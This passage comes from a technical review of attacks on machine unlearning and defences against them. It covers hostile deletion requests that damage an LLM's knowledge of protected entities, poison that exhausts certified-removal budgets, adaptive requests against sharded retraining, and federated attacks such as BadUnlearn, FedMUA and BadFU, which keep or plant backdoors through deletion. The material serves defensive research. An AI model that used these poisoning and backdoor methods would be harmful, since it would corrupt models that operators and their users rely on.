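For example, with $g_V = (3,1)$ and $g_U = (1,1)$, the fraction is $4/2 = 2$ and the corrected gradient is $(1,-1)$. This is perpendicular to $g_U$, so a small enough step along it barely changes the error on the deleted entities.

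An operator could skip the screening and question the model about its protected entities after each deletion. Li and colleagues tried this, flagging any entity whose score had dropped by at least 0.3 and was now 0.5 or less. The test left 25% to 35% of the attacked targets unflagged with one question per entity, and 5% to 18% with three. Some of those targets may have suffered little damage, so not all of them count as failures of the test. Repairing the flagged entities without the last loss term and the gradient correction revived more of the deleted material than SAUP did.

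Su and colleagues screen requests with less computation by predicting the damage from features of the texts, such as the distance between the forget set and the knowledge at risk, without reading the model's representations or running the deletion. In their main results, the predictions had rank correlations of up to 0.93 with the actual damage on subjects that the predictor had not seen. In a control experiment on Llama, with apparently the same procedure, the correlations were only 0.54 to 0.59. Even these lower correlations may be good enough to decide which requests deserve a full check.

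### The cost to the person who asked for deletion

The next table shows scores under gradient ascent before deletion, after deletion and after repair. The operator wants the targets' score to return to its original level and the proxies' score to stay low.

| Model and subject | Targets: before / after deletion / after repair | Proxies: before / after deletion / after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, general facts | 0.842 / 0.498 / 0.800 | 0.830 / 0.377 / 0.590 |
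| Llama, medical terms | 0.830 / 0.505 / 0.810 | 0.810 / 0.522 / 0.655 |
| Llama, social groups | 0.850 / 0.281 / 0.781 | 0.787 / 0.382 / 0.460 |
| Qwen, general facts | 0.840 / 0.695 / 0.770 | 0.828 / 0.670 / 0.690 |
| Qwen, medical terms | 0.925 / 0.683 / 0.848 | 0.828 / 0.718 / 0.703 |
| Qwen, social groups | 0.899 / 0.623 / 0.839 | 0.817 / 0.635 / 0.671 |

On Llama, the repair restored most of what the targets had lost, but it also undid 47% of the forgetting the operator had intended on general facts and 19% on social groups. On Qwen, the repair revived little, but there was less to revive because the deletion had hardly worked.

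If the proxies were real people with a right to erasure, the operator would have honoured their requests and then reversed nearly half of the effect to protect something else on its list. It would have to test the deleted entities again after the repair, and perhaps accept more damage to the protected ones. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable beyond a certain level of difficulty, where no single update can achieve the required forgetting without harming retained knowledge.

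Restoring lost knowledge can also create new gaps. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) retrained unlearned models on harmless knowledge they had lost. The retraining competed with the removal of the harmful material, and new gaps appeared in the models' other knowledge.

### Who decides what to protect

In the experiments, the protected list was the entire collection from which the attacker drew targets, so it included every target. A real operator would have to guess which entities to list. SAUP does not protect entities missing from the list, and an attacker who knew or guessed its contents would choose a target outside it. A list of famous companies, countries and diseases would be easy to compile, but it would leave small ethnic groups and rare illnesses unprotected, and fewer users would notice if a model began to describe those wrongly.

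A very long list can also weaken the intended forgetting, because more of its entities will overlap with any given request, and each repair may restore some of what the request was meant to erase. The list therefore affects requesters' rights as well as the model's quality, which is a reason to involve people other than engineers in choosing its entries.

Existing legal procedures give only partial guidance. The EDPB reports that some organisations struggle to balance the right to erasure against other rights and freedoms, and it recommends that compliance or legal teams take part in decisions to refuse or postpone a request. OpenAI's criteria include the requester's role in public life, the accuracy of the information and the public interest in keeping it available. These criteria concern the information the requester wants removed and do not directly address cases where a justified deletion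 would damage the model's knowledge of someone else.

An operator could at least publish the criteria for its list, let outsiders propose additions, and record which protected entities each request put at risk. It could draw part of the list from subjects users ask about, and add the groups that false descriptions would harm most, even if few people ask about them. No one appears to have tested these suggestions.

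### Larger models and attackers who adapt

Li and colleagues tested the attack on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but not on any as large as those that leading companies deploy. Hu and colleagues found that larger models store facts at closer to right angles to one another, which suggests that the attack might weaken with size. Li and colleagues measured only knowledge about entities, so neither the attack results nor the repair results show what happens to abilities such as reasoning or programming.

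The defence has also been tested only against attackers who ignore it. An attacker who knows the threshold could look for proxies that stay just below 0.9 in every layer and request the erasure of more of them. In the linear layer, an overlap of 0.88 moves the target 88% as far as the proxy, yet the defence does not protect a target below the threshold. The operator could lower the threshold, but would have to repair more entities after every honest request.

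SAUP's repair could also undo earlier deletions. Its loss keeps the error high only for entities in the current request that overlap with something on the protected list, so it doesn't penalize restoring what the model knew about a person deleted in an earlier month. To guard against this, the operator would have to include all past deletions in every repair and test those as well.

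## Choosing an unlearning method that withstands hostile requests

Once a request has passed the operator's checks, the harm it can still do depends on the unlearning method. Besides full retraining, sharded retraining and gradient ascent, an operator with a simple model can use certified removal. It adjusts the existing model and uses random noise to guarantee that the result is almost indistinguishable from a retrained model.

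| Method | What a hostile request can still do | What the method guarantees | Cost of one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Expose camouflaged poison or remove records the model needs | The deleted records have no influence | A full training run |
| Sharded retraining | The same, and force many shards to retrain | The same, if requests do not depend on published models | From part of one shard's training to a full run |
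| Certified removal | The same as full retraining, and force frequent retraining | Near-equivalence to retraining, for models with a convex loss | Often under a second, until the error budget runs out |
| Gradient ascent | Destroy knowledge that nobody asked to remove | Nothing | A few training steps |

Even full retraining cannot protect a model from the loss of useful data. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* tests a classifier trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, deleting 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000 and retraining from scratch after each batch. Final accuracy was 83.2% when the deletions were random, 81.6% when requesters ranked the pictures once by their estimated contribution to accuracy and deleted the most valuable first, and 62.7% when they updated the ranking as they went. These requesters knew the whole training set and could delete any 36% of it, so the result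 applies mainly to large data suppliers and groups that withdraw together.

With SCRUB, an approximate method, the one-off ranking hardly lowered accuracy, possibly because the model kept what it had learned from the deleted pictures. The small drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that SCRUB gives better protection.

### How certified removal works

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, compare two probabilities for every set $T$ of possible models. One is the probability that unlearning a record $x$ produces a model in $T$, and the other is the probability that training without $x$ does. Removal is certified at level $\varepsilon$ if

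$$e^{-\varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{P\big(U(A(D), D, \{x\}) \in T\big)}{P\big(A(D \setminus \{x\}) \in T\big)} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the two probabilities differ by at most about 10%, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ by a factor of up to 2.7. A looser version also allows a small failure probability $\delta$.

The operator starts with the Newton step, which moves the parameters towards the optimum of the retained data. For most losses the step misses that optimum slightly, and even a tiny error can reveal the deleted record. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each record has its own weight. If the record had never been in the training data, its weight would be exactly zero, so any nonzero weight shows that it was. The operator therefore adds a linear term with random coefficients of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the loss before training, which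 hides errors of limited size.

To know whether the noise is still sufficient, the operator keeps a running upper bound $\beta$ on the error. Each deletion adds

$$\gamma\, \lVert X \rVert\, \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert\, \lVert X \Delta\theta \rVert$$

to it, where $\Delta\theta$ is the Newton step, $X$ is the matrix of remaining records, and $\gamma$ limits how fast the curvature of the loss can change. The noise can hide a total error of

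$$\beta_{\max} = \frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}}.$$

If a deletion would take $\beta$ past this budget, the operator retrains from scratch with fresh noise and resets $\beta$ to zero. With a squared loss, the Newton step is exact, so the operator needs no noise or budget.

On a scene-classification task, a deletion took 0.48 seconds and retraining took 124 seconds. The model could handle more than 10,000 deletions before retraining, but its accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary model. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) reports a smaller speedup for the same algorithm. After 1,000 deletions without retraining, the process was 6.4 times faster than retraining, and accuracy was 94.76%, compared with 96.18% for exact unlearning.

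The guarantee covers linear models with a convex loss. It also covers the last layer of a neural network if the earlier layers were trained only on public data that nobody will ask to delete, or were trained under a strict privacy guarantee. It does not cover ordinary large language models.

### Poison that uses up the error budget

The size of the Newton step depends on the deleted record, so some deletions use more of the budget than others. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, turned this into an attack whose only aim is to waste computing time. The attacker contributes slightly altered records and later asks for their deletion. The alterations maximise the amount that deletion adds to $\beta$:

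$$\max_{D_p}\; \lVert X \rVert\, \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert\, \lVert X \Delta\theta \rVert \quad \text{with each record in } D_p \text{ close to a clean one.}$$

With $\sigma = 10$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the default settings in *Hard to Forget*, the budget is $10/4.39 = 2.28$. Suppose an ordinary deletion adds 0.02 to the bound and a poisoned one adds 0.25. The operator can carry out 114 ordinary deletions before the next one forces it to retrain, but only nine poisoned ones. If an update takes 0.04 seconds and a training run takes 15.6 seconds, as in one of Guo's tests, the average time per deletion rises from 0.18 to 1.6 seconds. Honest requesters share the same budget, so four poisoned deletions leave room for only 64 ordinary ones.

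Marchant and colleagues tested the attack on logistic regression with four datasets. They left the labels unchanged and kept the average pixel change within 5% of the brightness range. The second column of the table shows how many deletions the operator completed before first retraining the model, and the third shows how often it retrained over 500 deletions.

| Dataset | Deletions before first retraining, ordinary / poisoned | Deletions that forced retraining, ordinary / poisoned |
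|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all digits | 71.6 / 18.5 | 1.27% / 4.43% |
| MNIST, only 3s and 8s | 132 / 8.15 | 0.66% / 7.69% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 119 / 38.9 | 0.78% / 2.18% |
| Phone-sensor data on human activity | 42.2 / 8.95 | 2.37% / 9.37% |

Retraining became 2.8 to 11.7 times as frequent. The attacker needed only 20 to 50 poisoned records, less than 1% of the training data, for the results in the second column. The longer test used 500 poisoned records, about 4% of the pictures of 3s and 8s. Accuracy before any deletion hardly changed, so an ordinary performance test would not reveal the poison.

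The attacker does not need the operator's data, but does need to know the type of model. Poison made from similar data worked almost as well. On MNIST, it led to retraining after 19.0 deletions, compared with 18.5 for poison made from the operator's data. Preparing an attack on the 3s and 8s took about nine seconds.

Operators can enlarge the budget by adding noise, or make each deletion use less of it by strengthening regularisation, which penalises large weights. In one setting, ten times as much regularisation raised the number of poisoned deletions before retraining from 8 to 512, but lowered accuracy from about 95% to 92%. Filtering out records with large influence would also remove some legitimate ones. Guo and colleagues found that the digits with the largest Newton steps were oddly shaped 3s and 8s.

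At worst, the attack can make the operator retrain after every request, as it would have done without certified removal. That is a nuisance for the small models in these experiments, but it would matter more to an operator that had bought too little computing capacity because it expected deletions to require little computation.

### Fixing the cost of each deletion

An operator can choose a method that has no retraining trigger. In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) run a fixed number of noisy training steps on the retained data for every request. They compare each new model with the one the same process would have produced if the person now leaving had never contributed. Earlier deletions therefore do not count again, and neither the computation per request nor the limit on the noise grows with the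 number of requests.

The test used handwritten digits from 2,480 people, 100 of whom withdrew all their data. Full retraining took 200 steps per request and kept accuracy at 88.3%. With 51 steps per request, average accuracy was 87.4%, and with five steps it was 81.0%.

A slow-down attack can't trigger extra computation with this method, but the operator must add more noise when a request contains more records. A large hostile request could therefore lower the model's accuracy. Benarroch and colleagues did not test such an attack.

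Their guarantee also fails if the operator treats related requests as independent. They tested this with an extreme case, a person whose data consisted of 16 copies of one mislabelled image. An attacker tried to tell from the final model whether this person's data had ever been in the training set. After a single deletion request, the measured leakage was 0.15, below the certified limit of 0.30. After eight separately certified requests for the same data, it was 0.91. For an ordinary person's data, the leakage never exceeded 0.14. An operator should therefore merge requests from the same person or a coordinated group, or certify them jointly.

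### Requests that respond to published models

Sharded retraining has a similar weakness when requesters react to what the model reveals. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* illustrates this with a training set that contains exactly two copies of every record. The operator splits the set at random into three shards, and each shard's model recognises only the records in that shard. The three models decide by majority vote, so the ensemble is right about a record only if its two copies are in different shards, which is true of about two-thirds of the records.

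An attacker queries the ensemble and requests the deletion of every record it classifies correctly. Both copies of each remaining record are in the same shard, so the ensemble misclassifies all the remaining records. If the operator had randomly divided the remaining data again and retrained, the ensemble would have classified about two-thirds of them correctly. The operator retrained every affected shard correctly, but the result is very different from an ensemble retrained on a new division, because the attacker used the published answers to learn about the original random division and chose deletions to match it.

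The same weakness appeared in neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST when the shard models were public. The researchers guessed that each record belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it, and deleted records from half the shards. The results differed measurably from those of full retraining. An attacker who wanted to waste computing time could use the same method to choose one record from every shard.

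The proposed repair is to add randomness to what the operator publishes, using differential privacy, which limits how much any output can reveal about one hidden input. Here the hidden inputs are the operator's random choices, such as how the data is divided into shards, rather than the training records. If the outputs reveal almost nothing about those choices, requests based on the outputs can hardly depend on the choices, so the original guarantee holds approximately.

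Each noisy answer still reveals a little, so the operator has to retrain fully after about

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8\,\varepsilon'^2 \ln(1/\delta)}$$

predictions, where $\varepsilon'$ is the privacy loss per answer and $\varepsilon$ the total allowed. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\varepsilon' = 0.001$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, that is about 2,260 predictions. A busy service would reach this limit very quickly, and an attacker could use it up with ordinary queries. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* concedes that its theorems will not give useful parameters in most realistic settings. In the experiments, much less noise during training was enough to hide the difference from full retraining, at a modest cost in accuracy, but this shows only that the noise defeated one particular attack.

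The same paper lists certified removal among the methods that already withstand such requests, because these methods are deterministic or draw their randomness after the request arrives. But Guo's algorithm draws its noise before training, so it is unclear whether this reasoning applies to it.

### Why gradient ascent can fail on honest requests

Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the forget set, but a retrained model need not have a high error there. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, show this first for a forget set $D_f$ drawn at random. A retrained model has not seen those records, so they are like new test data to it, and

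$$P\big(|\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{forget}}| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp(-2\,|D_f|\,t^2).$$

If a retrained model would score 90% on new pictures, it should also score about 90% on the deleted ones. For 1,000 deleted pictures, the chance that the two accuracies differ by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. An operator that pushes accuracy on the deleted pictures down to 10% has made its model less like the retrained one, and will probably damage performance on new pictures too.

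The problem is statistical dependence, meaning that the forget set and the retain set carry some of the same information. A special case of their logistic-regression analysis makes this plain. Suppose every record supports the same single weight $w$, with loss $e^{-w}$, and training adds a penalty of $0.05\,w^2$. The best weight is 1.75. Deleting some of the records leaves the average loss unchanged, so retraining gives 1.75 again. Gradient ascent with a correction for retained data minimises

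$$\underbrace{e^{-w}}_{\text{retained}} - \underbrace{e^{-w}}_{\text{forgotten}} + 0.05\,w^2,$$

which gives $w = 0$. The model has lost everything it knew, and the operator would have done better to leave it alone. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that for some sizes of forget set, stopping early doesn't help either, because even the first step goes in the wrong direction.

The CIFAR-10 experiments compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings of gradient ascent, with or without training on retained data, either barely changed the model or ruined it. In some runs the model seemed to forget ten random images, but an operator could have found those settings only by comparing the results with retrained models. In one of the better cases, removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter as much computation as full retraining.

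A hostile requester can create this dependence deliberately by choosing records that resemble retained ones, as Ma and colleagues did with their condensed images. Keeping the unlearning method secret would not help much, because their attack does not require the attacker to know it.

The criticism does not apply to certified removal, which does not try to raise the error on deleted records. It applies less directly when an operator wants to remove a dangerous skill from a language model, since the operator may want the model to perform worse at that skill than a retrained model would.

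Checking only accuracy can also miss an attack. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes malicious requests that preserve a model's predicted labels but distort its uncertainty. This could matter in a service that refers uncertain cases to a person.

### Batches, limits and scheduled retraining

An operator that retrains fully every 30 days does about twelve training runs a year regardless of how many requests attackers send, so slow-down attacks achieve nothing. Drawing new shards or noise for each run prevents requesters from exploiting the old ones. Attacks that use camouflaged poison or withdraw useful data still work.

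If the model is retrained every 30 days, an honest requester would wait 15 days on average and 30 at most, plus the training time. The longest wait could exceed the GDPR's one-month limit, so a three-week cycle would be safer. An operator that could easily retrain every week might struggle to justify even that delay. For a model that trains in a few hours, frequent scheduled retraining is probably the best choice.

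Batching means collecting requests and processing them together. With sharded retraining, it limits the computation for each batch to one full training run, even if an attacker targets every shard several times. Batching helps certified removal less because the worst-case error bound grows with the square of the batch size. Deleting ten records together can add 100 times as much to the bound as deleting one record, compared with ten times if the operator deletes them one by one. The bounds that Guo and colleagues calculated from real data grew much more slowly. The attack in *Hard to Forget* assumes that the operator deletes all the poison in one step, so batching does not defend against it.

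Batching also reduces the number of models that outsiders can compare. Such comparisons can reveal private data even if the operator retrains perfectly. Suppose an operator publishes the median of five salaries, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand euros, and uses the lower middle value when the number of salaries is even. When the person earning 60 withdraws, the median falls from 40 to 30, which reveals someone else's salary. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* proves that for some constructed tasks, an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting them one at a time.

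*Forget Unlearning* (2022) describes adaptive requesters by the number of published models they can use and the number of records they can change per request. An operator can reduce both, but the attack on duplicate records needs only one published model and could fit into a single batch. Such limits may also keep honest people from reacting to what a model reveals. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* gives the example of a company that accepts requests only before it releases an open-weight model. One person, Bob, sees no sign of his data and makes no request. After the company has processed everyone else's requests, the released model repeats his personal information, and it is too late for him to have it removed.

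Rate limits are harder to justify. With a limit of five records a day per account, a person with 400 photographs would wait 80 days, while an attacker could avoid the limit by using many accounts. If the operator instead processes 50 requests a day in total, 500 hostile requests delay everyone behind them by ten days. Splitting one person's deletion across several days can also weaken a certified guarantee, as the test with eight separate requests showed.

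A fairer limit, though untested, might depend on how much of the error budget a deletion would use. The operator can calculate this before changing the model, and could postpone any deletion that would use more than 5% until the next scheduled retraining. In the constructed example, this would delay the poisoned deletions but not the ordinary ones. An attacker who knew the rule could make weaker poison that used just under 5%, but would then need about 20 deletions to force a retraining instead of ten. People with unusual data would also wait longer, though the operator would not refuse anyone's request.

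Large language models can take months to train, so scheduled retraining cannot meet a one-month deadline. An operator that uses approximate updates in the meantime can keep the last fully trained version and return to it if a request turns out to be hostile. But that version still contains what earlier requesters wanted removed, and Benarroch and colleagues' guarantee does not allow operators to keep such copies.

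## Unlearning when the training data stays with many clients

Stored originals, trial deletions and scheduled retraining all depend on the operator holding the training data. In federated learning, clients such as hospitals, banks or phone owners keep their own records and train a shared model. The operator runs only the central server that coordinates them and never receives the data.

### One round of federated learning

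Training repeats a cycle of three steps. The server sends the current parameters $w^t$ to the clients. Client $i$ trains the model on its own data and returns an update $g_i^t$. The server then combines the updates of all $n$ clients by an aggregation rule and takes a step of size $\eta$:

$$w^{t+1} = w^t - \eta\,\mathrm{Agg}\{g_1^t, \dots, g_n^t\}.$$

The standard rule, FedAvg, averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data. A hostile client can send any numbers, so other rules limit the influence of extreme values. Suppose five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 20 for one parameter. The average is 4.8, almost entirely because of one client. The median is 1.0, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is 1.03. Another rule, Krum, keeps only the update most similar to the majority.

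Deletion is harder when clients keep their own training data than in central training. The server has no stored record to compare with a request, and it cannot retrain without the clients, some of whom may have left. Subtracting a departing client's old updates does not remove all of its influence, because from the second round on, every other client trained a model that those updates had already changed. Most practical methods therefore combine a stored history of updates with some new computation by the remaining clients. FedEraser has those clients correct their stored updates at intervals. FedRecover estimates most updates from the history and has clients compute exact ones in certain rounds.

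### Hostile clients during unlearning

Suppose the operator finds that some clients poisoned the model, excludes them and starts to unlearn their contributions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, consider an attacker who still controls some of the others. Those clients behaved honestly during training, so the operator had no reason to exclude them. When the server asks for new updates, they send ones designed to keep the model in its poisoned state. The attack, BadUnlearn, has the objective

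$$\min\; \big\lVert w^{\#} - \mathrm{Agg}\{g_i^t\} \big\rVert, \qquad g_k^t = w^{\#} - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w^{\#}) \ \text{ for each hostile client } k,$$

where $w^{\#}$ is the poisoned model. Rules such as the median rule out ordinary gradient methods, so the attacker fixes the form of the update in advance and finds $\epsilon$ by trial. The printed formula compares a model with an update, and under the training rule above the server subtracts updates. An update equal to $w^{\#}$ would then push the model away from $w^{\#}$, so the experiments presumably used a different convention.

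The experiments trained a small network on the MNIST digits with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The malicious clients first distorted training with the Trim attack, an established method. The operator then removed all 20, and 16 of the remaining 80 clients carried out BadUnlearn. The table shows the percentage of test digits that each model misclassified. UnlearnGuard, in the last two columns, is Wang and colleagues' proposed defence.

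| Aggregation rule | Poisoned model | Retrained from scratch | FedRecover, no attack during unlearning | FedRecover, BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard by distance, BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard by direction, BadUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 23 | 5 | 5 | 24 | 7 | 6 |
| Median | 41 | 7 | 11 | 39 | 14 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | 20 | 6 | 15 | 23 | 14 | 6 |

Under attack, FedRecover's error stayed close to that of the poisoned model. Two other unlearning methods, FATS and TFUA, ended with errors of 25% and 22%. Rebuilding the model from stored updates alone, without contacting the clients, prevented interference but produced a model that misclassified 90% of the digits, so avoiding the clients altogether does not solve the problem.

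The retraining figures come from runs in which nobody attacked the retraining, so they are not directly comparable. Sixteen hostile clients among 80 is the same share as 20 among 100, which was enough to ruin the original model. If an operator retrained with those 16 hostile clients, the new model would probably be poisoned too.

The attack needed little inside knowledge. When the attacker knew neither the honest clients' updates nor the aggregation rule, FedRecover's error was still 22% to 38%. The share of hostile clients mattered more, with the error rising from 12% to 89% as that share rose from 5% to 50%.

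BadUnlearn could also preserve a backdoor. With FedAvg, the trigger worked 99% of the time before unlearning and 98% afterwards, while the model misclassified only 4% of ordinary digits. With the median and the trimmed mean, the trigger worked at most 3% of the time after unlearning, but those rules had already limited its success rate to 1% during training.

### Predicting updates from stored history

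UnlearnGuard asks clients for as little as possible. The server keeps every global model $\tilde w^t$ and every client's update $\tilde g_i^t$ from the original training. After excluding the known attackers, it starts again from the initial model and predicts what each remaining client would have sent:

$$\bar g_i^t = \tilde g_i^t + H_i^t\,(w^t - \tilde w^t).$$

The second term corrects the stored update for the difference between the new model and the old, poisoned one. $H_i^t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the client's loss. The server approximates it from recent rounds with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm. The clients compute exact updates in the first five rounds to give L-BFGS a starting point.

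The server then tests each prediction. In the distance version, a prediction passes if its largest distance from any of the client's recent stored updates is no more than the largest distance between any two of those updates. If the stored values for one parameter are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the largest distance between two of them is 0.2. A prediction of 1.15 passes because its largest distance from a stored value is 0.15, and a prediction of 1.5 fails because its largest distance is 0.5. If a prediction fails, the server asks the client for its exact update.

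The direction version compares the angles between updates, then rescales each accepted prediction to the median length of the client's recent updates. As printed, the test accepts a prediction if its highest cosine similarity to any stored update is no greater than the highest similarity among the stored updates. That threshold is 1 because it includes each update's similarity with itself, so almost every prediction passes, even one that points the opposite way. If the experiments used the printed test, this version's better results must come from the rescaling.

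In both versions, the server tests its own predictions but not the exact update that a client sends after a prediction fails, though it may rescale that update. A hostile client can still do harm in those rounds and in the first five. The defence seems to work mostly by giving such clients fewer opportunities. It still worked in a test where the attacker knew the filtering rule, with errors of 5% to 16%.

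UnlearnGuard helped less with more elaborate aggregation rules. With Bulyan, Krum and FLAME, the poisoned models had errors of 13%, 10% and 6%, and after UnlearnGuard the errors were between 8% and 13%. There was little damage to repair, and with FLAME the repaired model was slightly worse than the poisoned one. All the tests used MNIST, one of the easiest image datasets.

### What the error bound assumes

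Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between the unlearned model $w^t$ and the model $\ddot w^t$ that retraining would have reached after the same number of rounds:

$$\lVert w^t - \ddot w^t \rVert \;\le\; q^t\, \lVert w^0 - \ddot w^0 \rVert + \frac{1-q^t}{1-q}\,\eta M, \qquad q = \sqrt{1-\eta\mu}.$$

$M$ limits the error of a single prediction, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a single bowl whose curvature never falls below a minimum, the honest training step in each round shrinks the distance between two models by the factor $q$. A wrong prediction then adds at most $\eta M$ to that distance. If both models start from the same parameters, the first term is zero. With the experiment's learning rate of 0.0003 and 2,000 rounds, the second term is at most $0.6M$.

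The network in the experiment does not have a strongly convex loss. On an uneven loss surface, honest training can move two nearby models apart, so small prediction errors may grow from round to round instead of shrinking. The proof also uses a weighted average of the updates, although the experiments include the median and several other aggregation rules.

Another assumption is that the operator detected every malicious client during training. If it missed one that had sent harmful updates, those updates remain in the history, and the server will base its predictions on them. The distance test cannot help, since it measures agreement with the same history. Even if the operator detected every earlier attacker, other clients could wait until unlearning begins to attack. The proof assumes that each exact update is the true gradient of the client's loss, so it limits the harm from inaccurate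 predictions but not from a client that sends false updates. The evidence that the defense works against BadUnlearn is therefore experimental.

Complete detection is more realistic for some attacks than for others. Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, warn that simple statistics of the updates may fail to separate malicious from honest clients, because a backdoor can leave the main task intact. Their detector raises each client model's error on ten clean images and observes how the model responds. On six backdoor attacks, it did better than other methods that used the same amount of clean data. But no detector can identify a malicious client that has not yet done anything wrong.

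### A deletion request aimed at one person

*FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack made through the deletion request itself. In its example, several banks train a credit-rating model together, and one bank wants the model to give a low rating to a particular customer of a competitor. The bank first uses influence functions to find the records in its own data that most help the model rate this customer correctly, and keeps those that share one label. It then shifts the features of these records towards the customer's and asks for the altered records to be deleted. The model unlearns more about people like the target than it would after an honest deletion request.

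The server cannot check the altered data against stored records, because it sees only the update that the client computes after its supposed deletion.

Chen and colleagues tested two unlearning methods, FedEraser with 20 clients and KNOT with ten. KNOT works with clusters of clients. Two clients were hostile, and the ratio of malicious requests was 0.3%. The table shows how often the model misclassified the targets, averaged over both methods and four aggregation rules. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

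| Dataset | Ordinary unlearning, similar clients | Attack, similar clients | Attack, clients with different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 7.5% | 91.2% | 70.0% |
| MNIST | 0.6% | 83.7% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.4% | 92.5% | 83.8% |

Overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on average. Robust aggregation hardly reduced the attack's success rate. With FedEraser on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 95% of the time under FedAvg, 90% under Krum and 85% under the median. On a dataset of real credit records, the closest to the imagined case, it succeeded 55% of the time.

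The attack succeeded less often as more honest clients joined, so a consortium of ten banks is more exposed than a service with thousands of phones. With one hostile client in 20, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 10% on MNIST. Chen and colleagues call their attacker black-box, but influence functions require gradients, and a client in federated learning receives the whole model in every round.

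Chen and colleagues observed that malicious updates were unusually large in the early rounds, so their defence has the server flag updates above the upper quartile and multiply them by a small factor. With a factor of 0.1, the attack's success fell to 35% on Purchase, 15% on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10. This threshold would always flag about a quarter of the clients, including honest ones with unusual data. The attacker could also send smaller updates over more rounds, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

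### A backdoor that appears after deletion

*BadFU* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) brings camouflaged poisoning into the federated setting. In its example, a hospital wants a shared diagnostic model to classify the hospital's own X-rays, marked with a faint pattern, as low-risk. The hospital trains on poison samples that have the pattern and the false label, and on camouflage samples that have the same pattern but correct labels. It later asks to have the camouflage samples deleted.

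The attacker does not have to match any gradients, which would be impractical because the model changes in every round. Averaging in the honest clients' updates dilutes any effect of the poison that remains despite the camouflage. The experiments had five clients, one of them malicious, and the poison made up less than 2% of all training data. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen class.

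| Dataset and network | Before deletion | After retraining | After FedEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 24.1% | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 19.9% | 92.0% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.6% | 99.3% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 11.3% | 91.0% | 49.2% |

As in central training, the most thorough deletion helps the attacker most. The attack's success rate also rose under SIFU, a certified method, from 14.7% to 85.6%. Honest clients' deletion requests did not activate the backdoor. The camouflage was weaker on CIFAR-100, where the trigger already worked 39.6% of the time before deletion. Doubling the camouflage reduced this to 26.8%.

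Robust aggregation made the attack harder to notice. With the median or the trimmed mean, the trigger worked 1% to 7% of the time before deletion and 77% to 96% afterwards. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor and wrongly flagged a clean model.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the server compare the data in a deletion request with the distribution of honest training data. But a federated server has access to neither, so the clients would have to reveal something about both. They also propose adding noise during unlearning, which lowers accuracy somewhat, and searching for backdoors again after each deletion. *Does 'federated unlearning' in AI improve data privacy* (Yazdinejad and Fitz-Gerald, 2026) recommends validating where requests come from and watching for repeated ones. The BadFU attacker would pass both checks, because it makes a single request about its own data.

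Setting aside everything else the client contributed would remove the poison here too, though nobody appears to have tested this against BadFU. With five hospitals, each honest request to unlearn a few patients' records could then remove a fifth of the model's training data.

### Putting back what another client deleted

A client can also reverse someone else's deletion. Quan and Montana (2026), in *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning*, study a system that makes deletion exact and cheap. All clients share a fixed network that extracts features, and the server trains only a linear classifier on top of it. For that it needs two sums over the training data, $S$ for products of features and $G$ for products of features and labels. The classifier is

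$$W = (S + \gamma I)^{-1} G,$$

with a small constant $\gamma$. To delete data, a client sends its share of both sums and the server subtracts it.

With a single feature, let $A = S + \gamma$, so that $W = G/A$. The attacker adds 1 to $G$ and sees $W$ rise by 0.1, so $A$ must be 10. After another client's deletion, the same addition raises $W$ by 0.125, so $A$ is now 8 and the deleted share of $S$ was 2. If $W$ was 0.5 before the deletion and 0.45 after it, $G$ fell from 5 to 3.6, a drop of 1.4. The attacker then undoes the deletion by submitting new data that adds 2 to $S$ and 1.4 to $G$.

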